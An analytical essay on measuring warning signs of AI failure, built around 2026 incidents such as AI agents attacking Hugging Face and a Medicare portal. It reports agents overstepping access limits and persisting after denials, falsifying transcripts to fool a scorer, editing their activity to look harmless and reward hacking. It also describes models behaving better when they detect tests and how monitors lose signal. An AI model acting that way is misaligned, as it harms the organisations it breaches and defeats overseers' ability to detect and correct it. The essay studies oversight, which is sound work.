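In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. It was a real breach for Hugging Face, but a near miss compared with a more destructive attack. AISI's ten runs were near misses by any definition.

A plain count of near misses can mislead. According to OpenAI's training records, the rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. But the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all messages equally would have missed this increase.

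Analysts could instead weight each event by its chance of leading to harm, as the American nuclear regulator does for reactors. The malicious code that the maintainer refused would have a weight of 0.025 (0.05 × 0.5) if maintainers approve such code one time in 20 and someone runs the approved code before it is removed half the time. Companies would have to measure these failure rates, for example by sending harmless imitations to reviewers who have agreed to take part.

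An AI agent that fails to cause harm in one way may try another, which a faulty reactor pump cannot do. When people challenged AISI's agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. That chance would be higher if the agent learned from each refusal, and higher still if agents shared what they learned. Weights calculated for single attempts will therefore be too low for persistent agents.

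Analysts also have to agree on what caused an event before they can group it with others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations suggest different precautions, because locking up the answers would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

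### Counting human interventions

When OpenAI's monitor for long-running models detects signs that a model may be bypassing a limit, it can pause the session to let the user decide whether to continue. These pauses provide two useful measures, the number per 1,000 sessions and the share that users judge justified.

A fall in the first figure could mean that the model behaves better, that the monitor is less sensitive or that users approve everything. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less, so the number of pauses would probably have fallen even if the model had not changed.

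A company can test the reviewers of an AI system's actions by mixing in harmless but realistic staged bad actions and recording how many the reviewers stop. Suppose they stop 40 real bad actions in one month and 80% of the staged ones. If they caught real ones at the same rate, there were probably about 40/0.8, or 50, in total. If they stop 24 the next month but only 40% of the staged ones, the total was probably about 60. Interventions fell by 40% even though bad actions rose by about 20%. Real bad actions may be harder to spot than staged ones, in which case these estimates are too low.

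Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. They warn that oversight without that power can create an illusion of control. The intervention count for such a system would be low because its overseers cannot intervene, whether or not the system is safe.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers measure this by using another model to flag replies whose written reasoning treats the situation as a test. The share of replies flagged in testing is informative only when compared with the share flagged in real use.

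If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its measured misbehaviour rate can be far lower than the rate users experience. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.2% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.56%, while users will experience a rate of about 1.9%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.29%, and the developer may announce that misbehaviour has nearly halved even though users would see no improvement.

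An agent can also mistake the real world for an exercise, and may then do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

Models are less likely to recognise a test when it is more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The model judged that it was being tested about as often in these replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

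### A new baseline after every update

A model update can change every measure at once. A new version may take 35 steps on a task that took the old one 20, only because it checks its work more thoroughly. An alarm set on the old version would then go off for every user. If the operator resets the alarm to fit the new version, it won't detect any deterioration that came with the update. The drone experiments had a similar weakness, because the baseline for a drone that was faulty from the start would include the fault.

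Replaying old conversations with a new model helps isolate changes in the model's behaviour. The conversations and the grading stay the same, so a difference in the results should come from the model. Williams and colleagues tested how well such replays predict behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For 13 large changes, in which the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 7 times, which is about what chance would produce.

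The replays were much worse at forecasting the rate itself. For the release of GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

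Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A perfect copy is hardest to build for agents because their tools depend on websites and files that change from day to day. The main study left out OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

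Changes in rare behaviour remain hard to detect even with this much data. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 replies takes about 2.4 million replies in each sample, more than the whole study contained, and the model may be replaced before an operator has graded that many. Independent researchers are worse off because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and outsiders can rarely see them. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions.

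Anyone who replaces the model that grades a system's replies should first run the old and new graders on the same replies. Otherwise, a stricter grader will make the system look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. This reasoning was often revealing in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI found that models that tried to deceive an automatic grader were highly explicit about it in their reasoning.

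To measure how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehaviour, an engineer can collect 100 runs with known misbehaviour and show them to the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions. Suppose the monitor catches 90 with the reasoning and 60 without it, at the same false alarm rate. If the figures for the next model are 65 and 60, that model's reasoning barely helps the monitor. The new model may behave no worse than the previous one, but later misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

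A model might stop revealing its plans because it does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or because it learns that someone is reading. Training can also have this effect. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the words that get flagged while acting as before. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the model's behaviour had not improved. One precaution is to keep a second monitor that is not used in training and compare its alarms with those of the first.

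The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. In the observed cases, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and did not seem to be trying to falsify their reasoning.

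More reassuringly, OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the final logs its graders and monitors receive. The two findings may concern different logs or different runs. Every measure in this section depends on an accurate log, so an operator needs at least one record that the agent can't access. AISI's alert came from such a source. Three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the network.

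An AI used to read the logs may itself mislead investigators. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Does slower recovery carry over?

A drone's resting state is steady flight, and a gust of wind is a disturbance. An AI agent's resting state might be working on its assigned task within its permissions. A disturbance could be a broken tool, a refused request or a message from another agent. Recovery would mean returning to permitted work or stopping to ask for help.

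An engineer could measure how quickly an agent recovers from a disturbance by briefly blocking a harmless tool and counting the steps until the agent returns to permitted work. If the share of off-task actions halves in 5 steps with one version and in 15 with the next, the fraction of the disturbance that remains from one step to the next has risen from 0.87 to 0.95. OpenAI noticed a roughly similar difference but did not measure it. Earlier models that met a restriction would stop and return to the user, while the long-running model often kept trying.

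That was a jump from one model to another, however, and critical slowing down requires a gradual approach to instability. A deployed model usually stays fixed between updates, so the signal may not appear. Long sessions are a better place to look for it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, which could gradually weaken their tendency to return to permitted work.

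More misbehaviour in long sessions doesn't prove that an agent becomes more likely to misbehave as a session goes on, because longer sessions also provide more opportunities. An agent with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its task at each step will leave it at least once in about 10% of 100-step sessions and 63% of 1,000-step sessions. To find out whether the risk is rising, an analyst would have to compare the chance per step early and late in a session.

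The Hugging Face attack showed little sign of a slow approach of this kind. After a way in appeared on the message board, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly took part. A single message can change what an agent is doing within a few steps, so a statistic that needs hundreds of steps would come too late, as it does for a drone whose propeller snaps.

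Training may be a more promising place to look for warning signs than deployment. A model in training changes gradually under a known pressure, and engineers can measure it as often as they like and save earlier versions for comparison. The successful lake and drone experiments had similar advantages. OpenAI found, in hindsight, that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs behind the attack. Engineers could give each saved version the same blocked-tool test and see whether recovery slows before the probing increases. They would also need to test training runs in which the probing never increased, to measure the false alarm rate.

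## Warning signs in the organisations that build AI

An AI developer's logs can show when an agent broke into a website, but not why the company then waited a month to tell the website's owner. To learn that, outsiders have to watch how quickly the company reports trouble, which promises it keeps, and what happens to staff who object. Outsiders had several chances to do this in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents in which models under test reached real systems outside the test.

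Nobody has yet shown that any of these signs predicts a failure at an AI developer. Four of the leading developers had incidents in the same year, which leaves few developers without incidents to compare them with.

| Possible sign of erosion | Measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow disclosure | Days from event to discovery, and from discovery to notice | The company searched old records and found old events |
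| Weaker commitments | Promises removed or loosened without new safety evidence | The old promise was unworkable |
| Work that nobody stops | Share of serious incidents after which someone halts the work | The danger had already passed |
| Staff warnings | Share of staff who leave after raising a specific safety concern | Staff have become freer to speak |
| Reports that go nowhere | Time from a staff report to a change in practice | The report was mistaken |

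### How long the companies took to tell

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system had repeatedly denied the agent access, but the agent kept looking for another way in. OpenAI conceded that its models had done things it had not intended.

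Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The figure of 84 days combines the American date of the break-in, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.

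| Case | Event | Company finds it | Company tells those affected | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | September |

The total delay combines the time until discovery, which depends on how well a company monitors its own systems, and the time from discovery to notice, which depends on what its managers decide to do. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare incident and at least another 29 days to report it. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to find its earliest case, but then only three days to notify the organisations it could reach. Anthropic's head of safeguards was describing only the time from discovery to notice when he told an Australian parliamentary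 inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

Slow discovery can have an innocent explanation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. But monitoring network traffic can also reveal incidents. The British testers whose agents attacked real people online found out within three days because their security team noticed unusual traffic. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic itself thought it could have done more to review its network logs.

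Both companies found these incidents only because the attack on Hugging Face had made them look. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now going through its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it finds a break-in from that month, the delay in finding it will be close to a year, and OpenAI's average delay will rise even though the company is searching harder than before. The average also leaves out undiscovered incidents, so a company that never searched its records would have no delays to report.

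OpenAI's 29-day delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that it had been waiting for more complete information. During the delay, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a report by Guardian Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the break-ins and its handling of them.

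OpenAI eventually gave notice in a short email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an address where members of the public can send tips. Its security team may have seen the email as a routine vulnerability report, for which such an address is normal. In the email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords, so anyone who scores companies on how quickly they give notice should also check how much of the first notice turned out to be right.

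### One contractor, several companies

Anthropic's tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an AI security firm. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the models could reach the open internet, and they attacked real systems that they mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular was also the contractor in the Google and Meta cases.

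If three companies each checked their own tests, that would provide some protection, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaving a test network open in a given year, all three would do so in the same year about once every 8,000 years. If one contractor sets up all three networks the same way, a single misunderstanding can open all of them, and the chance of that could be as high as 5% a year.

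The shared supplier also makes the break-ins at three developers weaker evidence that governance is eroding across the industry, because they partly reflect one fault counted three times. The developers still bear some responsibility, since they could have checked for themselves whether the networks were closed. Anthropic accepted this when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

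Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, describe how a breach at one AI vendor becomes a breach at every government body that uses it. Their account is a classification drawn from existing literature, which they have not yet tested on real cases. A company could still apply the idea by listing the supplier of each safety check it relies on and counting how many different suppliers there are.

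AI companies can also share outside reviewers. METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is also reviewing Anthropic's evaluation processes, according to The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026). This lets METR compare two companies, which is valuable because so few outsiders can see inside either. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will probably miss it at both.

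The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* quotes the company as calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this, since the models had false information and kept to their assigned task. But one model concluded that its target was probably real and continued attacking it. The classification matters because engineers would respond to an operational failure by closing a network route, but to an alignment failure by retraining the model. An auditor could ask a second team to classify each incident without telling them the first team's decision.

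### The dropped pledge and the pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

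Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone gives the lead to rivals, who may be less careful, and makes nobody safer. Critics answer that the pledge to stop was meant for exactly this situation. Such a pledge is easy to keep while a company is far ahead or its models are harmless, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as keeping it was becoming harder.

As with a loosened reliability target or a longer greasing interval, the test is whether the organisation had new evidence that the looser rule was safe. Competition makes a promise harder to keep, but it is not evidence that the models have become less dangerous. By that test the change is a sign of erosion, and it fits Rasmussen's picture of cost pressure pushing work towards the accident boundary. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly, and the new policy commits it to publishing risk reports that outsiders can examine. Also,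 if managers would have broken the old pledge under pressure, it offered less protection than it appeared to.

The change is also a weak predictor because it was hardly unusual. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If most developers have loosened their rules, the loosening can't show which of them will have the next serious accident.

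What the companies did in the following months also fits poorly with what they had written down. Five months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic began stopping work:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Halts all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models |
| August | Anthropic | Reports that it has paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
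| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Each of these could be evidence that governance failed or that it worked. A company with good safeguards would rarely need to stop its own training, so a pause usually means something went wrong earlier. But it also means somebody had the authority to stop the work and used it. By contrast, OceanGate's three-strikes rule and NASA's constraint on shuttle launches apparently never stopped a dive or a flight.

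OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a safeguard worked. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI withheld the model after it failed its safety evaluations. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to sell it within weeks, and withheld it before any customer had used it. This suggests that OpenAI did not treat the evaluations as a formality, since a company that did would have been tempted to call the result borderline.

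The September pause is encouraging too, mainly because of its speed. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff had let work continue for weeks after seeing the first warning signs. After an agent got round limits on its internet access on 20 September, the company stopped the affected training run and announced a much wider pause within about five days.

However, all of these actions came after the Hugging Face attack had become public, when governments and reporters were watching. It would be more informative to know how often the companies stopped work before then, when nobody outside would have noticed if they hadn't. The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop, and the companies have kept full discretion over it. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which only OpenAI can judge. If it had published a condition, such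 as a maximum rate of unsanctioned actions in a fixed set of tests, an outsider could have checked whether it waited long enough.

A count of pauses, like a count of exemptions from a release freeze, means little by itself. An auditor could track the share of serious incidents followed by a pause, how long each pause took, and the reason for restarting.

### Staff who object

O'Neill and Ghaffary report that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Lawmakers have reason to listen to so many people with inside knowledge. The petition is much less useful as a sign that governance is eroding at a particular company, because it was about the speed of the whole industry. Someone could sign it while thinking that their own employer's safeguards were excellent.

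Warnings about a specific safeguard are more informative. OceanGate's director of marine operations lost his job after reporting flaws in the submersible's hull, and anyone who knew this had good reason not to board it. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing one company's priorities, which is closer to what an outsider needs. But the incidents of 2026 came more than two years later, and Anthropic, which he joined next, also had break-ins.

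The number of people who leave an AI company over safety concerns also depends on how many people it employs. If 1% of staff leave for this reason each year, a company that grows from 1,000 to 5,000 people will go from 10 such departures a year to 50 with no change in how it treats its staff. Dividing by the number of staff corrects for this.

Silence from staff is harder to correct for. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, so outsiders could infer very little from a lack of public complaints. The pressure has since eased, and a Californian law that took effect in January 2026 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. If complaints rise over the next few years, part of the increase will come from people who previously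 kept quiet.

A company can also weaken without anybody objecting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists organisational drift through over-reliance on AI as one way safety infrastructure could deteriorate, though its reviewers propose this as a possibility and did not observe it.

### Reports that go nowhere

Companies that use AI may have a different problem, which is that the people who see the trouble can't act on it. The best-known guide for such companies is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested how well it would work at an imaginary lender. One scenario was workflow drift, in which staff come to rely on an AI system in ways nobody planned.

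For a lending assistant built on a language model, the drift scenario produced 20 responses:

| Judgement | Responses that earned full marks |
|---|---|
| The framework fits the system as people really use it | 16 of 20 |
| The response would improve the company's governance | 7 of 20 |
| The response would plausibly reduce the risk | 0 of 20 |

Simons and Broniatowski conclude that seeing workflow drift is not the same as correcting it. That sounds right, and it resembles what happened with the Titan's strain gauges, but nobody at a lender took part in the study. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote all 120 responses, playing an executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the system's owner, and a language model scored them. The prompts described the problem, so the simulated staff never had to notice it. The figures show how GPT-5.5 writes about workflow drift when asked to, and collecting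 more of its responses would not show how real lenders behave.

The comparison between roles has the same limitation, and the scoring rules also account for much of its result. All 30 responses written as a top executive earned full marks for governance value, compared with 18 for line executives, 6 for middle managers and 3 for system owners. To earn full marks, a response had to connect the problem to someone with the authority to fix it, and an executive already has that authority. Simons and Broniatowski don't claim to predict how real staff would behave, treat the breakdown by scenario as diagnostic only, and suggest repeating the exercise with people.

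A company could have someone report a realistic but harmless problem, then record how long the report takes to reach a person who can change something. The Medicare email provides one unplanned measurement of this kind. Staff at Services Australia opened it after about 35 hours, because they checked that inbox once a day. They confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth. One report is not enough to judge an agency, but if a similar report had taken two days to follow the same path a year earlier, the slowdown would be worth investigating.

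A more popular indicator for companies that use AI is the share of employees who use tools their employer has not approved. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which more than 80% of workers did so, and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI service. They argue that none of the five main governance frameworks they examined covers this in enough detail for a public body. With unapproved use this common, simply checking whether it occurs would flag nearly every organisation, the same weakness that foam loss had as a warning sign on the space shuttle. The proportion of employees who share confidential data would probably distinguish better between organisations.

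### Risk indicators and outside ratings

Banks use key risk indicators to measure how much danger they face and key control indicators to measure how well their safeguards are working. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has proposed that AI developers use them in pairs, so that a rise in a risk indicator automatically requires an improvement in the corresponding control indicator.

Suppose a model attempts an unsanctioned action in 1 run out of 1,000, and a monitor stops 90% of those attempts. One run in 10,000 then ends in an unsanctioned action. The next model is more persistent and makes an attempt in 1 run out of 200. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, the monitor now has to stop 98% of attempts. If it still stops only 90%, unsanctioned actions become five times as frequent, but an engineer who looks only at the monitor's performance would see no decline. Tracking both the attempt rate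 and the share of attempts stopped reveals this increase in risk, even when nobody has relaxed a safeguard.

However, the developer usually measures both numbers itself, and managers can improve them without improving the safeguard, as refinery managers learned to do. An outsider could keep the staged attacks secret until the day of the test.

Some outside organisations already grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index based on companies' policies, published test results and answers to questions. In December 2025 it graded eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grades, but none got more than a C+.

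Those grades came before the incidents of 2026, so we can run a small test of whether companies with lower grades were more likely to have incidents. The three companies with the highest grades all had incidents, as did Meta, which had a lower grade. If the other four companies had none, there are 16 ways to pair a company that had an incident with one that didn't. The company with the incident has the higher grade in all 12 pairs that include one of the top three, and it can have the lower grade in at most the 4 pairs that include Meta. The AUC, which here is the share of pairs in which the company with the incident has the lower grade, is therefore at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 for chance.

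Eight companies are too few to show that good grades are dangerous. Companies earn better grades on the index for publishing information about their safety work, and those companies are also the most likely to search their records and publish what they find. They probably also run more hacking tests on more capable models. A company with a poor grade and no known incidents may have had several that nobody looked for. This kind of test can't distinguish safer companies from those that disclose less until all developers have to report on the same terms.

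### What the reporting laws will reveal

The company could choose whether to tell anyone about the Australian break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government has since promised such a duty. In November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

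Other places are further ahead:

| Law | Start | Deadline | What outsiders will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code of practice | No routine publication of individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
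| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A yearly report by a new state office |

The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, but has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

These deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident. If the Medicare case had fallen under New York's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, and under California's 15-day limit by about 27 August. This would have shortened the 83-day delay by between 14 and 26 days. The first 54 days would have been the same, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. A deadline that runs from discovery even gives a careless company a slight advantage over one that searches hard. Requiring companies to search their test records at fixed intervals would deal with this and make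 their delays comparable.

The Medicare case might not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's definition, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a foreign government's server and hurts nobody probably falls outside it. The reports also go to a regulator, which may have no duty to warn the organisation whose server was accessed. If a law left out such near misses, regulators would receive reports only of disasters, which are so rare that learning from them takes decades.

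Another obstacle is that California will publish totals without company names, to protect trade secrets and security. The totals can show whether serious incidents are increasing across the industry. But only the state government will know which company filed which report, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether companies with slow disclosure, weakened promises or unhappy staff had more serious incidents.

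Regulators will have the information to test whether a warning sign predicts serious incidents, but there are too few companies for a reliable comparison. Suppose a regulator watches ten developers, five of them show the sign, and three of the ten have a serious incident in the following year. The strongest possible result is that all three had shown the sign, and this would happen by chance 8% of the time. The regulator would do better to compare teams or projects within each company, where there are hundreds of cases a year. For example, it could check whether the teams that left staff reports unanswered for longest in one quarter had more unsanctioned actions in the next.
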